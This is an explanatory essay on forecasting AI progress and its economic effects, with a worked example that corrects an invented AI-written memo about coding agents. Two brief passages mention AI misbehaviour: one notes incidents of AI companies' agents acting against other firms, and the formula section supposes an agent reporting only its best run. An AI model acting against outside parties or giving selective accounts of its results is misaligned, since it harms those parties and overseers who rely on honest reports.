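Growth of 100% a year could last for less than 15 years, but the table shows how unusual even a few such years would be.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with outstanding records and members of the public. The median forecast for annual US GDP growth was 2.5% in every group. Under a "rapid" scenario, in which AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, experts expected growth of around 4%, and the economists alone expected 3.5%.

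The researchers asked about capabilities and economic effects separately, which let them work out why the experts disagreed. Most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how fast AI would improve. Based on these medians, someone who became certain of rapid progress would raise a growth forecast by only about 1.5 points. Even a reliable trial with a spectacular result would therefore leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

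The survey measures opinions, and nobody has a track record of forecasting an economy in which machines outperform people at most work. But its results complicate one common explanation for the high forecasts. Moll and Imas find that AI insiders often predict double-digit growth, and Moll suggests that these insiders extrapolate from their own industry to the whole economy. Nolan reports that Moll compares this to Germany's 2022 gas crisis, when, Moll argues, industry insiders made the same mistake. Yet the typical AI employee in the survey expected the same 2.5% growth as everyone else, so the people making very high forecasts in public may not be typical of the industry.

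### What explosive growth would require

Moll and Imas accept that an ordinary growth model can produce explosive growth. Each added machine normally raises output by less than the one before, because there are only so many people to work with the machines. If machines can also do the people's work, this limit weakens or disappears, and the economy can invest its extra output in still more machines.

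Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, although passing 30% growth takes automation of about 50–70%. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI also does 30% of the economy's work, and growth reaches 15%. Applying Acemoglu's cost saving to 30% of tasks would give a one-time gain of about 4%. Forecasts for the same amount of automation can therefore differ widely, depending on how fast it arrives, how large the savings are and how much new investment follows.

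Moll and Imas list five assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy. A trial in a software department is weak evidence for this, because other industries have different work and may adopt AI more slowly.
- People continue to spend heavily on what AI automates. If they spend the savings on personal care, land or anything else that AI cannot supply cheaply, those become the limit.
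- Someone buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it. Anthropic's scenarios leave out the possibility that unemployed workers spend less.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value. Nolan suggests that incidents in which AI companies' agents acted against other firms have already damaged some trust, and that this might slow adoption.
- AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

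If each of the five assumptions independently had a 60% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be 8%. But they are not independent. AI that greatly accelerates research would probably also spread faster and do more kinds of work, so the true probability would be higher.

The models differ most in their assumptions about research. In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI speeds up research, but physical tasks still limit how fast research can go, and the benefits take decades to build up. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. They describe this as probably a lower bound, since new ideas in their model do not improve AI itself. More than one of their reviewers also thought they might be underestimating AI's effect on technological progress. A forecaster who expects AI to improve itself rapidly has a reason to go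 above their figures, but needs evidence about research across many fields, not just about software tickets.

Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They could win that bet even if growth reached 12%, so a win would not prove them right about double-digit growth.

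## Weighing one experiment against the wider record

A trial that passes all of these checks is still only one result. Suppose the department repeats the memo's trial with a fair baseline, counts only accepted work and finds that the agents' output doubles every four months, while in comparable departments it has doubled about every ten months. The forecaster then has to decide how far to move the estimate from the wider record's ten months towards the trial's four. Some claims don't need this weighing because one result can settle them.

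### What one success can prove

One success proves that an AI agent can fix a bug like this one, provided that nobody helped the agent and it had not seen the answer. It does not prove claims about typical performance, rate or date, such as "agents fix most such bugs", "agents fix twice as many each year" or "agents will match the department by 2028". If an agent succeeds on its only attempt, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The Georgetown–IBM demonstration proved that a computer could translate some Russian sentences, but it gave no evidence about the rate of progress, which Dostert needed to support his forecast of three to five years.

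A failure proves less than a success, because it shows only that certain models did not do the task with the tools and budget they had. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). AI could not yet do the task in March, but anyone who concluded that it would need years was wrong within eight months.

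Scores near zero are especially poor evidence about timing. On an S-shaped curve, a model's score barely changes while its capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, then rises quickly. A model close to success and one far from it can therefore both score under 1%. Ho and colleagues think their index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Of the two November scores, the 100% shows that a current model can solve the games, while the 70.3% is a better guide to how it does without special preparation.

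Erdil argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that extrapolation works for tasks AI already does with some competence and fails for tasks it can't do at all. Erdil's example is a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which left out programming, mathematics and image generation. For tasks AI can't do yet, Erdil would start from the computing power and data that a human brain needs. That approach gives a more than 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. But it assumes that the computing needed to find the right algorithm is equally likely to be any of about fifteen powers of ten, so it relies on a very rough guess where there is no trend to extrapolate.

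### The procedure and the formula

For claims about rate, date or typical performance, the procedure has four steps.

1. Make a starting estimate before looking at the experiment. The best source is a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to show how often, or how fast, such things happen. For the memo, these could be other departments that adopted agents. If no such record exists, the forecaster can use a broader trend, such as METR's time horizons or the ECI.
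2. State how uncertain the starting estimate is. A small uncertainty about growth becomes a large one over several years. Ho and colleagues extended their trend three years, to October 2028, and got a time horizon of 17 weeks with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They also warned that this naive forecast ignores whatever drives the trend.
3. Add the experiment, with its own uncertainty. This is how much the result would vary if the same department repeated the trial with other tickets.
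4. Discount the experiment for imperfect transfer, by adding a second uncertainty for how much such results vary from one setting to another.

The usual way to combine the two estimates is to weight each by 1/variance, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. Let T be the estimate from the trend and V its variance. Let E be the experiment's result, v its own variance and τ² the variance between settings. Then:

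combined estimate = (T/V + E/(v + τ²)) / (1/V + 1/(v + τ²))

variance of the combined estimate = 1 / (1/V + 1/(v + τ²))

In other words, the forecaster starts at T and moves towards E by this share of the distance:

weight on the experiment = V / (V + v + τ²)

A larger trial reduces v but does not change τ². If τ² equals V, even a trial with millions of tickets gets at most half the weight. For quantities that grow by multiples, T and E should be on a log scale, such as doublings per year, so that an estimate of half the true value counts as the same size of error as an estimate of double.

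The formula assumes that the errors in T and E are independent. That assumption fails if the experiment is already one of the points used to fit the trend line, because the experiment is then counted twice. The formula also assumes that neither estimate is biased in a known direction. If a forecaster knows that an agent reported only its best run, the remedy is to correct E, because increasing the variance would leave the estimate centred on the wrong number.

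If the gap between T and E is more than about twice the square root of V + v + τ², at least one of the variances is probably too small. It is then more useful to find out which one than to take an average.

### Where the variance between settings comes from

Development economists have studied this problem for longer than AI researchers, because they have often tested the same programme in many places. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (2020), Eva Vivalt collected about 15,000 estimates from 635 papers on 20 kinds of programme, such as cash transfers and deworming. For a typical programme and outcome, a prediction based on existing results got the direction of another study's effect right only about 61% of the time. Government-run programmes also had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities. A company may see a similar drop when it moves from a pilot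 run by enthusiasts to ordinary use.

When several settings have run the same trial, a forecaster can estimate the variance between them by subtraction:

τ² ≈ variance of the results across settings − average variance of each result

Suppose five departments measure how much time AI saves. Their results have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and each result has a standard error of 12 points. The variance of the true effects across departments, τ², is then about 400 − 144 = 256, so τ is about 16 points. Trials ten times as large would cut the standard error to about 4 points, but τ would still be about 16.

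A single experiment contains no information about τ, so the forecaster has to get a value from elsewhere. The three productivity experiments Acemoglu considered found time savings of about 12%, 40% and 56%. Their standard deviation is 22 percentage points, though part of that is due to chance. Naam's comparison of benchmark horizons with internal ones suggests that the spread can be far larger when the new setting is real work instead of another test.

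In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), Hunt Allcott showed that results from early trial sites can err in a consistent direction. The company Opower ran 111 randomised trials of letters that compared a household's energy use with its neighbours'. The first ten trials covered more than half a million households, so their results were very precise, but predictions based on them substantially overstated the savings at the next 101 sites. The utilities that joined early tended to serve more environmentally minded customers, and they sent the letters first to households that used a lot of energy.

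Adding τ² widens the range without moving its centre, so it does not correct an error like this. If a department volunteered for an AI trial because its manager expected good results, the forecaster should also lower E before combining it with the trend. The direction of the correction depends on the case. In METR's second developer trial, the people who valued AI most were the least likely to take part, which made the measured effect too small.

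Energy letters and cash transfers work through people's behaviour, whereas every customer of an AI company can use the same model. AI results might therefore transfer better between settings, but the tasks, existing code and reviewers still differ. These studies justify adding a variance between settings, but they don't establish how large it should be.

### How much the trend data can support

The starting estimate needs the same scrutiny as the experiment. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) describes an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public records up to 12 August 2026. The attempt failed because the records did not fit together, so Costa audited them instead.

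The audit covers 62 AI systems. Estimates of training compute exist for 43 of them and METR time horizons for 26, but only seven have both. Companies with closed models seldom disclose their training compute, and the sample has no compute estimate for any closed model released in 2026. METR has published no horizon for any of the sample's 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download. A forecaster who wants to predict horizons from compute has seven systems to work with, most of them from the same few years, and can't tell from them whether compute, better algorithms or changes in testing caused the rise in horizons.

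The audit also counted 71 quantitative results, of which 52 (73%) came from METR's time horizon programme. The results came from 16 sources, but Costa calculates that they are only as diverse as if they were split equally among 1.85 sources (1 divided by the sum of the sources' squared shares). These percentages describe Costa's sample, which is not a complete list of AI systems or tests.

Fifty-two measurements from one programme are worth much less than 52 separate studies, because they share tasks, human timings, scoring rules and a curve. If one of those is wrong, many results are wrong in the same direction. For n results whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another:

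effective number of results = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2 between them, 52 results are equivalent to 4.6 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are equivalent to about 2. Adding more measurements hardly helps, since at a correlation of 0.2 the effective number can never exceed 5.

ErnestScribbler found that shared errors distort a growth rate less than a level, unless they affect newer models more than older ones, as leaked solutions might. The ECI offers a partial check because it draws on dozens of benchmarks from many designers. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. This agreement is reassuring, but both measures rely mainly on tasks with clear answers, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

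Costa also tested whether two versions of METR's task set give comparable results, using seven systems with horizons on both the original set and the January 2026 one. A doubling of the horizon on the old tasks corresponded to multiplying it by about 2.3 on the new ones (a slope of 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39). Anyone who joined old measurements to new ones would therefore see an acceleration that came partly from the change of test.

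METR avoided this by measuring older models again on the new tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 then fell from 165 days to 131. Dividing 165 by 1.21 gives about 137 days, so most of that change matches the difference between the two scales. The link between the scales is imprecise. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in scale would take about 31 systems tested on both versions.

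### A trend that looked too slow within two months

Cotra's January 2026 guess of 24 hours shows that a well-documented trend can also mislead. The guess was slightly above the long-run trend in case growth had sped up, and Cotra gave a 20% chance to less than about 15 hours and 20% to more than about 40. By 5 March, Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative. Cotra did not take METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, but the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours.

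METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra, roughly 40 hours, is at the upper edge of the January range. The long-run trend was therefore too slow, but the March revision to over 100 hours was too high. One reason may be that a surprising measurement is better evidence about the current level than about the rate of growth. If Cotra had moved the level to 12 hours and kept the long-run doubling time of seven months, the December forecast would have been about 32 hours. With the faster doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have been about 82 hours. This is hindsight about a single case, but the formula supports the same conclusion, because it gives one measurement with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours little weight against years of data on growth.

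### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, one report, METR's assessment of AI progress at Anthropic, led some of the best-known AI forecasters to move their dates by a year or more. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, working the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time posts. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

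METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold growth rate on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave rates between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

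Readers cannot check most of the other evidence because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster.

### How AI Futures revised its forecasts

Five days later, the group behind *AI 2027* published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), converting METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. (Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74.) In August, the group had estimated the chance of an acceleration that large by November at under 4%, even with its most aggressive model.

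Their forecasts concern a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which they define roughly as the point where a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three August authors, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the authors expected it in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change.

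The group did not rely on one calculation. The table shows when each method predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| The August model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November | February 2027 |
| AI's research judgement keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| AI's contribution per ECI point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
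| Anthropic's share of automated research tasks keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of their speed-up keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on data from Anthropic and several use the same estimate of acceleration. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues used three methods to date a related milestone, full automation of coding, and took the similarity of the dates as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. But one report overturned their forecasts less than three months later.

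### The case for so large an update

METR measured something close to what the forecasts are about. Forecasting automated AI research at a leading company from evidence gathered inside such a company requires much less extrapolation than forecasting results for a whole department from a ticket trial that covers a few tasks. The variance between settings should therefore be smaller than for most experiments.

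A doubled pace of progress also implies that AI already does a great deal of the work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if labour and computing matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra suggests that the labour speed-up may now need to be about tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

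Mowshowitz notes that a single jump in capability, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, could explain the data from public models alone, with no lasting change in pace. Anthropic's unreleased internal models fit that explanation badly, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A result that was very unlikely under a model is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster had thought there was a 20% chance that the August model was badly wrong, and that if it was, an acceleration of 1.7 or more had a 50% chance of occurring. If the acceleration really is that large, the chance that the model is wrong rises to about 76%, and it would make little sense to keep the model's old dates.

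### The case against

The doubling may have a cause that has nothing to do with AI doing research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the leading ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast. The field's leading scores did not double their pace a second time. Each company seems to have sped up once, so Anthropic may have sped up because it adopted the training method behind reasoning models later.

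Earlier evidence fits this explanation. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed them to reasoning models. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January figures, expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025. Its judgement that AI is now the main cause relies on evidence outsiders cannot see.

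The public data are also consistent with a smaller change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a one-off jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. Hiring may have contributed too, since two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it. dprkay still leans towards METR's figure of about two, but thinks progress reached that pace only recently and that the figure was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026.

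Other measurements of uplift are lower than Cotra's argument requires. The median answer in OpenAI's staff survey implies that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, not four to nine times. Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI, and an uplift of only about 3.5 would double progress under the rough formula Kwa cites. Even so, the main support for a figure near ten is staff's own impressions, and such impressions were badly wrong in METR's 2025 trial.

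One company can also accelerate without the whole field accelerating. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total grew, even though neither company's growth had sped up.

### How far the report should move a forecast

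The formula helps locate the disagreement. Suppose a forecaster expected AI to be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 and gave a 4% chance to 1.7 or more, roughly as the August model did. Suppose also that METR's range of 1.3 to 3 has an 80% chance of containing the true value, and that AI caused exactly 80% of the acceleration. Only the results are shown here, because the next section goes through this kind of arithmetic step by step.

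| Assumption | Weight on METR's estimate | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The starting estimate was as certain as the August model implied | 37% | 1.4 |
| The same, with a variance between companies for a forecast about the whole field | 20% | 1.3 |
| The starting estimate deserved twice as wide a range | 70% | 1.5 |
| METR's estimate is exact | 100% | 1.7 |

The second row uses a τ of 0.3 on the natural log scale, about the gap between METR's estimates of 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers.

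Keeping only the model runs that match 1.7 amounts to using the last row, so the February 2027 date leaves out METR's own uncertainty. The date also depends on unusual runs, since such an acceleration was very unlikely under the model. Lifland and colleagues' other methods, which do not filter the model in this way, give later dates. A large update is reasonable for anyone who had little confidence in the old model, and such doubt is fair after the dispute over *AI 2027* showed how much these models depend on the choice of curve. But the public evidence alone does not justify treating 1.7 as established.

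How much a forecaster should update also depends on what they had already taken into account. Mowshowitz made only minor changes because he had already accepted what the companies said about their progress. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Opus 5.5. METR's analysis used Anthropic's data, so someone who had already moved to 1.5 because of Anthropic's estimate should not count the same data again. The new evidence was METR's outside judgement of those data, along with the redacted material.

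The same report can also deserve different weights for different claims. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the METR report, if its findings are correct, as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. Davidson updates only moderately towards an "intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating after that point until AI far surpasses people. The doubling counts against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments already prevents AI from speeding up research. In an earlier version of the argument, Davidson notes that such a shortage could still slow progress later.

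Data from 2027 should help distinguish the two explanations. If a new training method caused the change, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at about the present rate, or more slowly as the method matures. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the scores should rise even faster, unless something else limits them.

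## A worked example: correcting an AI-written forecast

The invented memo equates AI agents that closed 120 tickets in two days with 30 engineers. It predicts that the agents' output will double every six months and match that of a 480-engineer department in 24 months. The inputs used to correct the memo below are also invented, including the "wider data". Real studies serve only to check whether a value is plausible. Some inputs differ from those tried in earlier sections.

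### Correcting the level

Suppose the trial's tickets were easier than the department's usual ones. The department times its engineers on them and finds that each ticket takes an hour, so an engineer closes 8 in a day instead of 2. Colleagues then spend 15 minutes reviewing each of the agents' 120 fixes and accept half.

| Step | Arithmetic | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| The memo | 120 tickets / 2 days = 60 a day; 60 / 2 | 30 |
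| Fair baseline | 60 / 8 | 7.5 |
| Accepted work only | 7.5 × 0.5 | 3.75 |
| Minus review | 120 × 0.25 hours / 2 days = 15 hours a day; 15 / 8 = 1.875; 3.75 − 1.875 | 1.875 |

The new level leaves a much larger gap to the threshold:

480 / 1.875 = 256 = 2⁸

8 doublings × 6 months = 48 months

The level has fallen 16-fold, which adds four doublings to the memo's four and so doubles the wait.

An acceptance rate of one half is realistic. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 changes in which coding agents tried to make open-source software run faster. The projects merged 57% of the changes on which they had reached a decision.

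The estimate of 15 minutes of review per ticket may be too low. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites a figure from Google, where developers spend an average of about 60 minutes getting a change from submission through review to final integration. Those changes may be larger than a one-hour ticket, but even 30 minutes of review per ticket would take 30 hours a day. That is exactly the time that the accepted tickets save, so the agents would save no time overall.

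On the other hand, the table counts review time for the agents' fixes but not for the engineers' fixes, which also need review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through only 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. If a human fix also needs 15 minutes of review, each accepted ticket saves the department 75 minutes instead of 60. The agents then equal 2.8 engineers, and the date moves about three and a half months earlier. The rest of the example uses the simpler figure of 1.875.

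### Whether the earlier trial needs the same corrections

The 48-month figure depends on assuming that the older model's trial needs the same corrections. That model closed 30 tickets a day. With the same baseline, acceptance rate and review time per ticket, it does the work of about 0.94 engineers (30/8 × 0.5 − 7.5/8). This is half the newer model's 1.875, so the doubling time is still six months.

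A small difference in acceptance between the two trials would change the net figure considerably, because that figure is one fairly large number minus another.

| Acceptance in the earlier trial | Net engineers then | Doublings a year | Wait for eight doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.56 | 3.5 | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 0.94 | 2.0 | 4.0 years |
| 60% | 1.31 | 1.0 | 7.8 years |

Acceptance can also change for reasons other than the quality of the work. In Qi and colleagues' data, the acceptance rate rose from about a third to 70% with the agent's track record in the project, while the kind of fix made no clear difference. If the department's reviewers trusted agents more by the time of the newer trial, some of the measured growth would be due to that increased trust.

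Real data don't provide a standard correction for this. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when its work was scored by automated tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers. That is strong evidence of a gap in level. The evidence on growth is mixed, because acceptance by maintainers improved faster than test scores in one of the three projects and more slowly in the other two. Correcting both trials alike is therefore a reasonable default, but the department could instead look up the older model's fixes and have the same people review them.

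### Correcting the rate

Suppose that the two trials give 2 doublings a year with a standard deviation of 0.5. That is fairly generous, since it implies that each trial's net result would vary by only about 13% if the department repeated it. The 95% range is roughly 1 to 3 doublings a year:

8 / 3 = 2.7 years

8 / 1 = 8 years

Now suppose that records from other departments show accepted work doubling once a year, with a standard deviation of 0.2. (METR's time horizons have doubled faster than that, but they measure the difficulty of tasks, not the volume of accepted work.) In the weighting formula, each estimate counts in proportion to 1/variance, which is 1/0.2² = 25 for the wider data and 1/0.5² = 4 for the trials:

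(25 × 1 + 4 × 2) / (25 + 4) = 1.14 doublings a year

8 / 1.14 = 7.0 years

This treats the trials as if they had sampled the department's ordinary work. Easy tickets over two days are a different setting, so the trials need a between-settings standard deviation as well. With a value of 1, their weight falls to 1/(0.5² + 1²) = 0.8:

(25 × 1 + 0.8 × 2) / (25 + 0.8) = 1.03 doublings a year

8 / 1.03 = 7.8 years

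The value of 1 is a guess. Vivalt found that accounting for the characteristics of studies of development programmes appreciably reduced the differences between them. A forecaster who compares only departments with similar code and similar tickets could therefore justify a smaller value.

The weakest number left is the 0.2 for the wider data. METR's estimates of growth in time horizons show how hard such precision is to achieve. The interval around its trend since 2023 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.3 doublings a year. The choice of period adds much more. METR's trends since 2019, 2023 and 2024 amount to 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year, and the standard deviation of those three figures is 1.1. Records from a handful of departments are unlikely to be more reliable than that, so a standard deviation of 1 is easier to defend:

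(1 × 1 + 0.8 × 2) / (1 + 0.8) = 1.44 doublings a year

8 / 1.44 = 5.5 years

Allowing for more uncertainty in the wider data raises the trials' share of the weight from 3% to 44%, which makes the forecast date more than two years earlier. The forecast also becomes much less certain, which a single date would not show.

### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest as they are in the 5.5-year forecast.

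| Input | Values tried | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings a year | 3 or 1 | 2.7 or 8.0 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 10% shorter or 10% longer | 3.9 or 7.9 |
| Tickets an engineer closes in a day | 2 or 12 | 3.6 or 6.6 |
| Share of fixes accepted | 100% or 30% | 4.4 or 7.1 |
| Review time per ticket | 5 or 25 minutes | 5.0 or 6.6 |
| Threshold | 240 or 960 engineers | 4.8 or 6.2 |

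This forecast depends most on the growth rate, then on the shape of the curve. Both matter more than they did in the memo because the corrected level leaves eight doublings instead of four. Even a fourfold error in the baseline, like the memo's, moves this forecast by only about two years.

That ranking doesn't hold near the break-even point. If reviewers accept only a quarter of the fixes, or need half an hour for each, the net level is zero, so no growth rate gives a date. A department with figures near those values should work on its acceptance rate and review time before considering the trend.

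### What would justify an earlier date

From a level of 1.875 engineers, the memo's 24-month timeline would require a doubling every three months. Another two-day trial with a high ticket count would be poor evidence of that growth rate.

Evidence of faster general AI progress, such as the METR assessment that led Lifland and colleagues to move their dates, would help somewhat. If a similar acceleration raised growth across other departments from one doubling a year to two, the growth rate in the wider data would match the trials and the wait would be 4 years. That is still twice the memo's figure, because faster growth would not restore the lost level.

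The most persuasive evidence would come from five trials in the department itself, one every three months, each using tickets drawn at random from everything its engineers handle, with the same reviewers and rules. Even if each trial were as noisy as the memo's, together they would give a growth rate with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and it would need little or no adjustment for a change of setting. If the trials showed three doublings in the year, the agents would by then equal 15 engineers, and the combined rate would be about 2.9 doublings a year. The remaining five doublings would take another 1.7 years, or 2.7 years from today. Someone who had doubted the memo would then have good reason to move most of the way back to its date.

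### Tickets and the department's job

At the threshold, the agents would close 60 × 256 = 15,360 tickets a day. Reviewing them for 15 minutes each would take 3,840 hours, a full day's work for 480 engineers. The forecast would count the agents as matching the department even though reviewing their work would occupy all of its engineers. Probably no department has that many one-hour tickets a day to give them, either.

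Reviewing less would make the calculation look better. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 50.2% of agents' changes receive no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. But changes that projects accept can still have problems. When Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged fixes, 9 brought no significant speed-up or made the software slower, and 14 changed its behavior on inputs the tests did not cover.

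Even if review were free and perfect, agents could close as many tickets as a department without doing the department's job. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. Splitting that job into one-hour tickets would remove the part that makes it hard. Someone also has to decide which tickets are worth writing. At OpenAI, agents already do a large amount of research work, but the company reported in September that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Correcting the ticket count cannot make it measure that work, so the forecast has to state what it covers.

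### The corrected forecast

The combined growth rate of 1.44 doublings a year has a standard deviation of √(1/1.8), or 0.75. Its 80% range is therefore about 0.5 to 2.4 doublings a year, which gives waits of 16 and 3 years. The forecast also needs a chance that growth stops early, for example because reviewers or suitable tickets run out. The 20% used here is a judgement, and no formula produced it. The memo should then read:

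> In a two-day trial on one-hour tickets, our AI agents did as much accepted work as about 2 engineers, after we subtracted review time. If growth continues, we expect them to match the output of 480 engineers on such tickets in about 5.5 years, with an 80% range of 3 to 16 years. We see a 20% chance that growth stops before then. The estimate combines two trials with records from other departments. If it is right, the agents should do the work of about 5 engineers when we repeat the trial in a year. The estimate does not cover design, planning or anything else our engineers do outside these tickets, so it is not a forecast of when agents could replace the department.
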